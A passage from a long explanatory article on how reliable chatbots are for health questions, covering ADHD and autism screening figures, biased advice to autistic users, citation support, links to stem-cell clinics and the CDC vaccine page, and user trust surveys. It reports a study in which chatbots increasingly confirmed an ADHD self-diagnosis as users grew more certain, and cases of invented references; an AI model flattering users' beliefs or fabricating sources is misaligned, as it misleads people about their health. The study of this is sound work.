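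Even at these rates, the model would have produced many false positives. Of the 57 participants who reported an ADHD diagnosis, it would have flagged about 47, but it would also have flagged about 49 of the 246 who did not. For autism, it would have flagged about 28 people who reported a diagnosis and about 27 who did not. Around half of the people flagged for each condition had therefore reported no diagnosis of it, although some may have had the condition without knowing it.

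The true performance could well be lower. Participants already knew their diagnoses, and Sikström and colleagues could not rule out that a few told the chatbot. People who have been assessed have also practised describing the relevant history. The statistics are also somewhat inconsistent. The paper gives a kappa of 0.90 for autism, but the stated sensitivity and specificity imply about 0.6 in a sample with 31 autistic people. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a later review, calls the results early and in need of independent replication.

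Newer models can assess some of the behaviour a clinician would observe. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* tested seven versions of Gemini on home videos of children. The model rated features of each child's behaviour, and a separate program used the ratings to classify the child. Accuracy rose from 72.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, not far below the 92% to 98% that carefully selected human raters achieve. But Gemini did better on videos with clear signs of autism than on ambiguous ones, where families have more need of help.

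### What "this sounds like ADHD" is worth

How often a chatbot is right when it says "this sounds like ADHD" depends on prevalence, the share of people asking who have the condition, as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

chance of ADHD = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The table uses the rates from the GPT-4 interviews (82% and 80%) as a stand-in for a chatbot's and applies them to 10,000 people at three levels of prevalence. The lowest prevalence is the midpoint of NICE's estimated range for all adults, and the other two are guesses about people who already suspect they have ADHD.

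| Share of those asking who have ADHD | Correctly told "this sounds like ADHD" | Wrongly told so | Chance that someone told so has ADHD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 205 | 1,950 | 10% |
| 10% | 820 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 30% | 2,460 | 1,400 | 64% |

In the first row, 250 people have ADHD, and the chatbot flags 205 of them (82%). It also flags 1,950 of the 9,750 people who don't have it (20%). The chatbot therefore tells 2,155 people that they might have ADHD, but only 205 of them do. It would be right more often than wrong only if more than about one in five of the people asking had ADHD.

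Real screening results resemble the upper part of the table. *When conviction outpaces evidence* cites primary care data in which only about 12% to 22% of people who screened positive on a common adult ADHD questionnaire had the condition. A positive screen is still useful for its intended purpose, which is deciding who should have a full assessment.

A reassuring answer can also be wrong. At 30% prevalence, the chatbot would tell 6,140 people that they probably don't have ADHD, and 540 of them (9%) would have it.

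A chatbot's agreement with the result of an online questionnaire adds less evidence than a user may think, because both rely on the user's own account of the same difficulties. If depression is causing those difficulties, it will raise the questionnaire score and also affect what the user tells the chatbot. A teacher's report from 30 years ago would be more independent evidence.

### When only the user's certainty grows

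People usually ask about ADHD more than once. Between questions they may try an online test, watch some videos, recognise themselves and become more certain that they have it. *When conviction outpaces evidence* tested how this growing certainty affects chatbots' answers. Between July 30 and August 7, 2026, the study put 24 invented adult cases to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (3.6 Flash) and the Chinese chatbot Doubao (Seed2.1). Eight cases had signs that fitted ADHD, eight gave too little information to judge, and eight were better explained by something else, such as poor sleep or anxiety.

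Each case had two versions, which opened with the same message but differed in the four that followed. In the evidence version, the user added facts that a clinician would want. For example, one user who put off boring tasks said that they had trouble only with those tasks, had no similar problems in childhood and were otherwise doing well. In the conviction version, the same user reported a positive online test, said they recognised themselves in ADHD content, grew more certain and then asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis.

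Two raters judged whether each of the 1,440 replies expressed more certainty than the information supported. After the opening message, 9% to 10% of replies did so in both versions. By the fifth message, the figure was 11.8% in the evidence version and 38.2% in the conviction version. Most of the rise in the conviction version came before the user asked for confirmation, as the figure was already 29.2% at the fourth message. Across that version, 15.0% of ChatGPT's replies expressed too much certainty, compared with 20.8% of Gemini's and 30.8% of Doubao's.

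The chatbots responded much better to real evidence. The typical reply went from treating ADHD as possible to treating it as unlikely when the user gradually revealed a different explanation, and it stayed cautious when the added facts left the case unclear. The models can evidently take a missing childhood history into account once the user mentions it, but a user who is already convinced has little reason to bring it up.

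The rise looks like sycophancy, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the user's certainty, because by the fifth message the conviction version was also longer (106 words on average, against 67) and mentioned ADHD six times instead of once. Each set of messages also went into a new chat without the chatbot's earlier replies, which in a real conversation might have reinforced or tempered the user's belief.

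Two of the figures are hard to reconcile. The raters judged that 120 of the 144 replies to the final request for confirmation stayed within proper bounds, but they also counted 48 of the 144 as unsupported confirmations. They must have put at least 24 replies in both categories, so the overall trend matters more than the exact percentages.

A chatbot that cannot answer the question can still direct the user to someone who can. The share of replies giving appropriate guidance on what to do next fell from 84% to 68% over the course of the conviction version. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit published in November, shows that such advice also depends on what the user asks for. Replies recommended consulting a professional in 88% of cases when the request was for adult ADHD medication, but in only 44% when it was for an ADHD app. For app requests about autism and anorexia, the figures were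 55% and 99%. An app is less risky than a stimulant, but someone looking for an ADHD app may never have been assessed.

### The diagnosis aids that the US regulator has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised software that helps diagnose autism, though none of it is a chatbot. Moen (2026) quotes the agency's documents at length in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page from the app maker Veisund. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, current to September 4, 2026, had six entries for diagnosing autism in children, all from Cognoa or EarliTec.

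Cognoa's aid, which the FDA authorised in June 2021, calculates a single number, compares it with two kinds of threshold, and gives a positive result, a negative result or no result. In its main study of 425 children, it gave no result for 68%. Among the remaining 136 or so, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 79%. The FDA's decision describes the product as "an adjunct to the diagnostic process", so a clinician must still make the diagnosis.

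EarliTec's EarliPoint uses eye-tracking to analyse where a child looks. In a study of 475 children, it had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 80.7% against the judgement of expert clinicians. When the experts were unsure, sensitivity fell to 56.3% and specificity to 68.1%. As with Gemini and the home videos, the tool was less accurate in the cases where families most needed help.

These specificities are no better than GPT-4's 90% for autism in the Swedish-led interview study, but the figures are hard to compare because the groups were very different. The devices were tested on children, while GPT-4 interviewed adults, including healthy volunteers and people with conditions very unlike autism, such as alcohol or drug problems. Distinguishing those people from autistic adults is easier than deciding whether a child with delayed speech is autistic.

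Cognoa's aid gave no result for two thirds of the children in its study, whereas the five chatbots in the BMJ Open audit declined to answer two of 250 questions. Devices like Cognoa's also have a fixed purpose, published error rates and a clinician who reads the result, none of which a general-purpose chatbot has when someone asks it about autism at home.

The FDA's statements about these products are confusing. A November 2025 briefing for its advisory committee said that the agency had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health uses, but it also counted autism as a mental illness and gave autism diagnosis aids as an example of digital mental health products. Moen found nothing in the documents that reconciles these statements, so a headline that the FDA has approved no AI for mental health may or may not apply to autism.

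### Advice that changes when the user mentions autism

Someone with a diagnosis may mention it to a chatbot in the hope of more suitable advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the advice. They took 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous, honest or uninterested in romance, and for each wrote an everyday dilemma with two reasonable options. The dilemma for "introverted" was whether a worker, tired after a long day, should accept an invitation to drinks with colleagues.

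Six models then wrote 20 variations on each dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype. Every model answered every variation ten times under each of four conditions:

- The user did not mention autism.
- The user said they were autistic.
- The user claimed the stereotyped trait, for example by saying "I am introverted".
- The user claimed the opposite trait.

This produced about 345,000 answers. The researchers included the two trait conditions to check that each dilemma measured what they intended. If a model is more likely to advise staying at home when users say they are introverted, and also when they say they are autistic, it may be treating autistic people as introverts.

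Stating a trait or its opposite changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and mentioning autism did so in 36. Advice about invitations changed the most. The table shows how often each model advised declining them.

| Model | Autism not mentioned | User says they are introverted (or similar) | User says they are autistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 56% | 74% |
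| DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44% | 55% | 75% |

Across the six models, the share of answers that advised declining rose from 35% to 74% when the user mentioned autism. The effect size (phi, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek to 0.59 for Claude. In five of the six models, "autistic" shifted the advice toward staying at home more than "introverted" did, even though many autistic people want company and one cannot tell from the word how tiring a particular evening will be.

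The models also steered autistic users towards what they already knew. DeepSeek advised sticking with a favourite, such as a film the user had seen many times, in 73% of answers when the user mentioned autism and 20% when they did not. Mentioning autism had a smaller effect on dating advice. It reduced the share of Llama's answers that recommended going on the date from 51% to 31%, and it did not significantly change Gemini's advice. Five models became slightly less likely to recommend confronting someone, including Claude, which fell from 65% to 52%.

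Stereotypes explain only part of this. The confrontation dilemma was supposed to test whether models treat autistic people as dangerous, but DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to users who called themselves dangerous and less often to those who called themselves autistic. It seems to have treated autism as a reason to avoid stress rather than as a sign of danger. Wohn and colleagues also checked whether mentioning a trait and mentioning autism changed the advice most in the same variations. Each model's average correlation was low, between 0.01 and 0.33. A general tendency to give autistic users cautious advice fits the results better than twelve separate stereotypes.

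The team submitted the paper in September 2025, so all six models are now old, and most were small, cheap versions even then. The researchers also made each model choose one option, whereas a chatbot would normally discuss both and might suggest going for an hour. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models or on real messages from autistic users.

### Supportive or infantilising

Whether cautious advice is bad depends on who receives it. Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the results to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The paper's first author, who is also autistic, conducted the interviews.

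Participants disagreed sharply about the models' caution. One woman welcomed it because she did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout." Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real damage. A man who saw the same kind of advice thought it made some sense. Another participant said of the cautious answers, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several found the tone infantilising or clinical. The paper's title comes from one man's reaction to a reply that seemed to be written for someone without emotions.

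The same person could find the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. Opinions also softened when participants read a model's reasons. One woman had assumed from the bar charts that the reasoning was condescending, but changed her mind when she read an explanation that cited the user's comfort. A considerate explanation makes advice easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the advice was right or that the model would have given it to anyone else.

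Most participants said they would still tell a chatbot about their autism when asking for advice about other people. Many liked the more specific, step-by-step answers that disclosure seemed to produce. One man suggested describing the relevant traits instead of naming the diagnosis. The invitation results give this some support, because "introverted" also shifted the advice, but usually less than "autistic" did. A more precise description, such as "loud bars exhaust me, but I like these colleagues", would give the model more useful information than either label.

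### Why autistic people value chatbots, and what worries practitioners

Autistic people have good reasons to ask a chatbot about social situations. In earlier research that Wohn and colleagues review, many described chatbots as objective, supportive and free of judgement. Some use them to manage time, learn things or talk at length about an interest, and others because they are lonely or have faced stigma elsewhere. People who have often been told that their questions are stupid may be relieved to ask a chatbot instead.

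A 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, described in the review, compared a chatbot with a human adviser on communication at work. The autistic participants preferred the chatbot, citing its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. But qualified practitioners who looked at its advice thought that some of it could mislead or harm, and that it often assumed a neurotypical point of view, that of someone who is not autistic or otherwise neurodivergent. For example, advice to "just mention it casually" is little use to someone who has trouble judging what counts as casual.

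The practitioners and the users may both have been right, because they were judging different things. The users knew whether an answer was clear and whether they felt comfortable asking, while the practitioners were better able to predict how a colleague might react. But neither group could be sure what would happen if someone followed the advice, and practitioners who are not autistic can share the assumptions in the chatbot's answers.

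Some of the autistic participants also complained, mainly that the chatbot jumped to wrong conclusions about them. In other studies, people worried that mentioning autism would bring on the same stigma they met elsewhere, or that a data leak would reveal their diagnosis. Users who fear stigma face a difficult choice, because others found that they got suitable advice only if they mentioned autism.

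### Advice with nothing to check it against

A user who asks a chatbot whether to go for drinks on Thursday cannot check the answer against a guideline. Two sensible friends might give opposite answers, each right for a different person. Afterwards, the user learns only how the chosen option turned out. Someone who stays at home and feels rested cannot know whether going would have led to a friendship.

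Users also can't see the tilt in the advice from any single reply. The models told users to decline in 35% of answers even when nobody mentioned autism, so a single "decline" looks normal. On the averages above, just over half of the advice to decline that autistic users received would not have appeared without the mention of autism, but users can't tell which half. If a person asks about many invitations, a mild tilt toward staying home could leave them with a much smaller social life, even though each answer seems reasonable.

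One interviewee proposed asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the replies. This is the most direct check available to a user, but a single pair of replies can mislead, because at the rates in the invitation test it would show the shift about half the time at best, and two replies can also differ by chance. Repeating the comparison a few times in separate chats would help, with the chatbot's memory switched off so that it doesn't carry the diagnosis from one chat to the next. A consistent difference would show that mentioning autism changes the advice. The user would still have to decide which version suits them better.

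## Whether the links support the answer

A claim about vaccines or an ADHD medicine usually has a source that can be checked, and a chatbot that has searched the web will often link to one. Citation support means that the linked source exists and contains the information it is cited for. A link with citation support can still mislead, because the page may repeat an error or exist mainly to sell a treatment.

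*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and what they intend to do. Suppose a chatbot tells the mother of an autistic four-year-old that melatonin helps autistic children sleep, and links to a trial. The trial may not exist, or it may be real but about anxiety. It may also support the chatbot's claim, but only in teenagers who took a prescribed dose under a doctor's supervision, whereas she is considering melatonin gummies for a four-year-old. The article argues that the links chatbots usually display often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that.

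### How a link ends up beside a sentence

The chatbot usually rewords the user's question before sending it to a search engine. "Could stem cells help my son, who is six and autistic?" might become "stem cell therapy autism children", which drops the doubt in the question. The search engine ranks pages by signals such as how well they match the query and how many other sites link to them. These signals can favour good pages, but none measures whether the medical claims are correct.

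Software then has to pick out the useful passages, most commonly through retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how the software splits source texts into chunks and converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software also converts the question into a vector and retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. Closeness mostly reflects the topic. "Stem cells improved speech in autistic children" and "Stem cells did not improve speech in autistic children" contradict each other, but they share nearly all their words and can have very close vectors.

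In many systems, the model writes the markers that become links as it writes its answer from these passages, predicting them like any other token. It can take half a sentence from a page, complete it with something it learned in training, and attach the link to the whole sentence. According to the same paper, retrieval can improve medical answers, but the answers can still contain false statements, and tracing each fact to its source remains difficult, especially for complex questions.

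### References that do not exist

A model that answers without searching generates a reference the same way it generates any other text. It can combine a real researcher, a real journal and a plausible year in a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Graders found citations like this in both the rosacea audit and the BMJ Open audit.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. The rate of invented citations varied with the topic, but one expert had chosen all ten topics, so the paper presents this only as a hypothesis for others to test. It also notes that the same prompt may not produce the same references again. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat its sources and gets a different list, that doesn't prove that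 either list is false.

Rakap and colleagues suggest that clinicians encourage families to ask ChatGPT for references or links, since it typically didn't offer them in their test. That is sensible if the chatbot searches the web, but if it answers from training alone, the request may only lead it to invent references or links.

Web search should make wholly invented sources rarer, because the search engine returns addresses of real pages. Invented sources are also the easiest fault to catch, because the link doesn't open or a search for the exact title finds nothing. A dead link doesn't prove that the source was invented, though, because websites move their pages.

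### Real pages that do not contain the claim

A user has to read the linked page to find out whether it supports the claim, and the relevant sentence may be deep in a long paper or missing. SourceCheckup, a research project published in Nature Communications in 2025, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the finding that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents first.

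"Fully supported" is a demanding standard for a long answer. If each statement has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements will be fully supported only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per statement, it will be fully supported 82% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how a company could correctly say that 90% of its chatbot's statements are supported while a critic correctly reports that about two thirds of its answers contain an unsupported statement.

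Researchers led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce AI Research put 303 questions to popular AI search tools and scored the answers on eight measures of evidence and sourcing, a method they call DeepTRACE. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, about a quarter to nearly half of the claims made in search modes lacked support from the cited sources. In one "deep research" mode, which writes long reports, 97.5% of statements were unsupported. The questions were not specifically medical, so these figures can't be used as error rates for health answers.

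An unsupported statement may still be true. A chatbot can correctly state that methylphenidate often reduces appetite but link to a page about sleep, which gives the user no evidence for the claim. A figure as high as 97.5% suggests that the tool wrote most of its report without connecting its statements to sources, but the figure doesn't show that those statements were false.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with 100 claims on five topics prone to misinformation. They split each response into its smallest checkable statements, compared these with the cited pages, and also recorded whether the supporting pages were credible. Perplexity cited the most credible sources.

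Support and credibility can come apart in both directions:

| | The page contains the claim | The page does not contain the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible page | The user has good reason to believe the claim | A respected name appears beside a claim with no backing |
| Page that is not credible | The answer faithfully repeats a bad source | The link adds nothing |

Opening the link shows the user when the page does not support the answer. If the page supports the answer but is itself unreliable, opening it can make the problem worse, because the user finds the claim there and takes this as confirmation. Vykopal and colleagues designed their method partly to detect answers based on unreliable sources.

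GPT-4o and GPT-5 have both had several successors. No published test appears to have checked whether the links support the health answers given by models released in autumn 2026. Better models probably match their sentences to passages in the sources more accurately, but they still depend on what the search returns.

### When the source is selling the treatment

Stem cells are a good test of that dependence, because private clinics sell them for conditions they have not been shown to help. The largest and most rigorous trial of umbilical cord blood for autism found that an infusion did not improve children's social skills, according to The Transmitter's *Alternative medicine*. The same page reports that a US agency sent two warning letters about Liveyon, a Californian company that marketed "stem cells" for autism.

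Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells for autism, cerebral palsy and Alzheimer's disease, using questions a parent or relative might type, such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto to see whether location mattered, and collected 5,025 links, about nine per query. Simon Fraser University announced the study in November 2026, and the paper appeared in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal.

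| Who ran the linked site | Share of links | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research institutions | 49.1% | 2,470 |
| For-profit sellers of treatments | 23.4% | 1,180 |
| News media | 11.9% | 600 |
| Community organisations | 9.7% | 490 |
| Government and other public institutions | 3.7% | 190 |

The average answer therefore contained about two links to businesses that sell treatments, while there was an average of one link to a public institution for every three answers. This may be partly because health authorities have published little on stem cells for autism, whereas clinics that sell them have a financial incentive to write about them at length. Research institutes also seldom pay to promote their pages.

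The share of links that came from sellers varied widely: 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The simple average of these six shares is just under 20%, so the chatbots that relied most on sellers must also have tended to give more links. Such large differences on the same questions suggest that the search engine and how the product filters its results matter a great deal, and companies can change both.

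Grok's results show that a chatbot can avoid clinics' websites and still give bad advice, so chatbots shouldn't be judged by their links alone. Grok did poorly in the BMJ Open audit, which also included questions on stem cells, although the two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok.

Snyder's team classified the owners of the linked sites, so a link to a clinic does not show that the answer repeated the clinic's sales pitch. A chatbot might cite a clinic for the price of a course of injections, or as an example of a business making unproven claims. A research institution's page may also offer weak evidence, such as a small trial without a comparison group.

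Links to the clinics are a problem even when the chatbot's answer is cautious. Snyder says that chatbots present information as settled truth with "a little link to a supporting source that appears reputable". According to the paper, clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments have exaggerated the benefits, played down safety concerns and used scientific language to look legitimate. A parent who follows the link reaches a page that is designed to win customers and lacks the chatbot's caveats. The researchers also worry that some users will skip medical advice altogether.

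### Clinics that nobody asked about

Of the links to for-profit sellers, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a behavioural therapy for autistic people, although none of the researchers' questions mentioned ABA. There were slightly more links to these clinics than to government and other public institutions combined.

The researchers believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches, a form of search engine optimisation. An ABA clinic wants to reach parents of autistic children, and some of those parents search for stem cells. If the clinic publishes an article on "stem cell therapy for autism", the search engine returns it for that query. The chatbot may then cite the article as a source on stem cells, giving a parent who had never considered ABA a link to a clinic that sells it.

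This explanation fits the pattern, though we can't tell from the links alone why a clinic wrote a page. Some clinics may see their articles as a service to parents who already ask about stem cells. Such an article could even be accurate about stem cells, because a clinic selling a rival therapy has no reason to praise them. The conflict of interest would then affect what the article recommends instead. Snyder calls ABA controversial and the evidence for it mixed, and a clinic that offers ABA is unlikely to emphasize that.

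Some marketing agencies sell help with this kind of visibility. In a May 2026 press release, Higglo Digital (2026), a marketing agency in Pittsburgh, warned ABA clinics that parents now ask ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for a provider instead of using Google. Its founder said of the few clinics that ChatGPT names, "They aren't the best ones". He claimed they are the ones whose information AI can find and verify. The agency's warning is advertising for its own services, but it frankly describes what clinics would be paying for, which is to be easier for AI to find and verify, not to provide better therapy.

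Ordinary web search relied on poor sources before chatbots did. *Google’s Gemini AI schools Google Search on its risky stem cell results*, a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, complained that Google Search treated a Ukrainian clinic's website as a leading authority on stem cells for autism, and argued that Gemini handled the subject better. In another post, The Niche reported that Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results, drew on the websites of unproven clinics more often than not. The overview on cerebral palsy was largely wrong, and some of it seemed to come from a for-profit clinic in Ukraine. These are one blogger's examples and don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that software that summarises the top search results can repeat sellers' claims.

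### When the official page is disputed

Rakap and colleagues advise families to prioritise websites ending in .gov, .edu or .org, because these are more likely to contain evidence that experts have vetted. This rule would screen out most clinics, but it would also have sent a parent asking about vaccines and autism to the CDC, whose page on the subject changed on November 19, 2025.

The earlier version stated that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and cited a 2013 CDC study, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). The new version called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. Fitch (2025), in *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism*, reported that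 the new version also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link and announced a "comprehensive assessment" of the causes of autism.

After the rewrite, checking whether a link supports an answer can give the wrong result. Suppose one chatbot, trained before the change, correctly answers that vaccines do not cause autism and links to the CDC page without retrieving it. The page no longer supports that answer. A second chatbot retrieves the new page and gives the misleading answer that nobody knows whether vaccines cause autism, which the page does support. A careful user who opened both links would reject the first answer and accept the second, as would software that checks each statement against its cited source.

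A better answer would distinguish the CDC's position from the evidence. The CDC's page described the question as open in November 2025, but that wording doesn't show that the evidence leaves it open. A chatbot that mentions the page should say when it changed and what the studies found, so that the user doesn't mistake a new official position for a new scientific finding.

On November 26, national autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), from the Association of University Centers on Disabilities (AUCD), a US network. The statement cites nearly three decades of research, with dozens of high-quality studies of millions of people worldwide, that found no causal link between vaccines and autism. Scientific American quotes the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm's warning that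 "children will die" if the change discourages vaccination.

When organisations disagree, asking what they disagree about is more useful than counting how many are on each side, because many copy their advice from the same place. Studies of paracetamol in pregnancy conflict, so a cautious answer reflects the evidence. Large studies of vaccines and autism from several countries agree with one another but conflict with one agency's web page. Research from abroad is particularly helpful here because the US health department has no control over what Danish researchers find in Danish records.

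A sudden reversal is also a reason to ask what prompted it. When health bodies change their advice for a good reason, such as a large new trial, they normally cite it. The CDC could have made its new argument at any time in the past, because the argument doesn't rely on a new study. A user without medical training can notice this, even if they couldn't judge the older studies.

No one yet knows whether the rewrite changed what chatbots tell people. The closest evidence comes from Siebielec and Raciborski, who tested chatbots four months after the change and found that they still answered most vaccination questions correctly. The questions covered vaccination in general, so the test could have missed a change in answers about autism alone. A proper test would be to ask the same chatbot about autism with web search on and off, then check which answers relied on the CDC page.

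Some autism researchers expect more unreliable statements from the CDC, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. That is a reason to check the agency's newer claims about vaccines and the causes of autism against other sources, especially where they depart from its earlier advice. It is not a reason to discard the whole website, since a page on how to recognise dehydration in a toddler is not part of this dispute. Nor does the dispute make a clinic's page as good as a government's, because the clinic still has something to sell.

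## How people check answers, and how often they do not

Verifying an answer means checking it against something else, such as a guideline, a source document or a clinician. Pollsters measure this by asking people what they do, which can cover a whole country but depends on memory and honesty. Experimenters record the links people open and the searches they run, which are harder to misreport, but their participants are few and know they are being studied. People report much more checking than the recorded clicks show.

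### How far users trust the answers

Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* describes a survey of 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Among those who get health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, and 23% called it not too or not at all accurate. Larger shares of the people who get information from health care providers (65%) and major health websites (48%) called it extremely or very accurate, while social media rated lower than chatbots.

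| Share of each source's users who rate its health information highly | Chatbots | Social media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convenient | 48% | 40% |
| Easy to understand | 41% | 30% |
| Personalised | 23% | 11% |
| Accurate | 18% | 7% |

The 18% figure mostly reflects people who seldom ask chatbots about health. Pew included those who do so only rarely, and judging by its percentages, frequent users made up about one in six of the group. Of the frequent users, 45% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of the others. People who already trust chatbots may ask them more often, and regular use may also build trust, since many mistakes go unnoticed. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but frequent users seem less inclined to doubt what chatbots tell them.

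People who use AI for health questions are much more likely to be satisfied with the answers than to trust them. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF's poll from early 2026, in which 92% of people who had used AI for physical health questions were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, as were 85% of those who had used it for mental health questions. A person can be satisfied with an answer and still doubt its accuracy, for instance if it helped them decide what to ask a doctor.

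Many users also believe they can spot a false answer. In KFF's poll of May 2026, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, and 80% were confident that they could do so with information from a doctor or other professional, according to *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly* (Becker's Physician Leadership). In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults were *not* confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. That question covered information of every kind, so the two polls don't measure the change exactly, but confidence has probably grown. KFF also found that people who use AI for health information are more confident than those who don't.

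This kind of confidence is not evidence of skill, because the pollsters did not test whether people could spot a false answer. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked about health information in general, half of Americans said it was at least somewhat difficult to know whether what they came across was accurate. Of those who came across conflicting information, 54% had trouble knowing which to trust.

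### Going on to see a professional

For most people, the obvious way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask a doctor. In the KFF poll of February and March 2026, 29% of adults had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year. About 42% of that group, or about 12% of all adults, never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

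Not all of them needed to follow up with a professional. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to book an appointment, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis has already seen a doctor. The poll shows how many people relied on the chatbot without then consulting a professional, but not how many of them should have.

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. In that survey, 14% of users said they had skipped seeing a provider because of what the AI told them. Only one in four adults had used AI for health, so this amounts to at most 3.5% of adults, or about nine million people based on West Health's figure of over 66 million users. Some of them will have been right to stay at home and avoided a pointless appointment. Others may have skipped care they needed, given how often the chatbots in earlier tests treated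 a worsening asthma attack as something that could wait a day or two.

The 42% and the 14% are easy to confuse. Someone who asked about a rash, got a sensible answer and thought no more about it counts toward the 42%, but counts toward the 14% only if they say the AI's advice was the reason they did not go.

Another KFF finding is often applied to chatbots by mistake. After its May 2026 poll, KFF's researchers said that most users of social media and AI trust their own ability to judge health information, "which is perhaps why few take steps to validate" it. The figures behind "few" come from social media users alone. Of these, 36% follow up with a professional every time or most of the time, 35% consult another online source and 21% check a government health website. According to its published questionnaire, KFF (2026) asked 1,486 people a related set of questions about why they turn to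 social media for health information. Chatbot users may check more or less often than social media users, because they have gone looking for an answer, whereas health videos often appear unasked.

One poll did cover whether people check AI answers, and its results are much more encouraging. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that most people who use AI for medical information take steps to check the sources and the information. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 adults online and found that 62% had used AI tools for medical information, under a definition broad enough to include Siri and Google Assistant. Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works, so it has an interest in people looking things up. "Taking steps to check" could mean anything from reading a guideline to glancing at the name of a website, and few people like to admit to a pollster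 that they don't check what they read.

### Whether lay people can tell good answers from bad

People might not need to look anything up if they could recognise a poor answer by reading it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether they can in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025). They showed 300 people medical answers from either doctors on an online health platform or GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Physicians had already rated the model's answers as accurate or inaccurate.

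Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated GPT-3's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. Relying on answers more than their accuracy warrants is called overtrust. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the finding is about readers more than the model, and newer models write more persuasively.

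In a smaller comparison of more recent chatbots, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to answer 30 questions posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The physicians saw clear differences and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and urgency, but the lay raters liked all three chatbots about equally.

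This falls short of proving that lay people can't judge medical answers. The researchers asked the two groups different questions. Physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm, while lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. There were also few bad answers to catch, as the physicians flagged invented facts in only 0.7% of their ratings of Claude and in none for the other two. Claude may have lost marks for completeness because the researchers limited the length of its answers but apparently not the others'. There were only ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, and half were still studying for a degree.

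The ChatGPT answers that the physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A reader who prefers the clearer of two answers could therefore be choosing the worse one. For Gemini, however, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy scores, so lay judgement has some value. With only 30 questions, either pattern could be partly due to chance.

The Oxford experiment gives a similar impression, since participants picked the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions barely more often than they would have by chance.

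### Who opens the links

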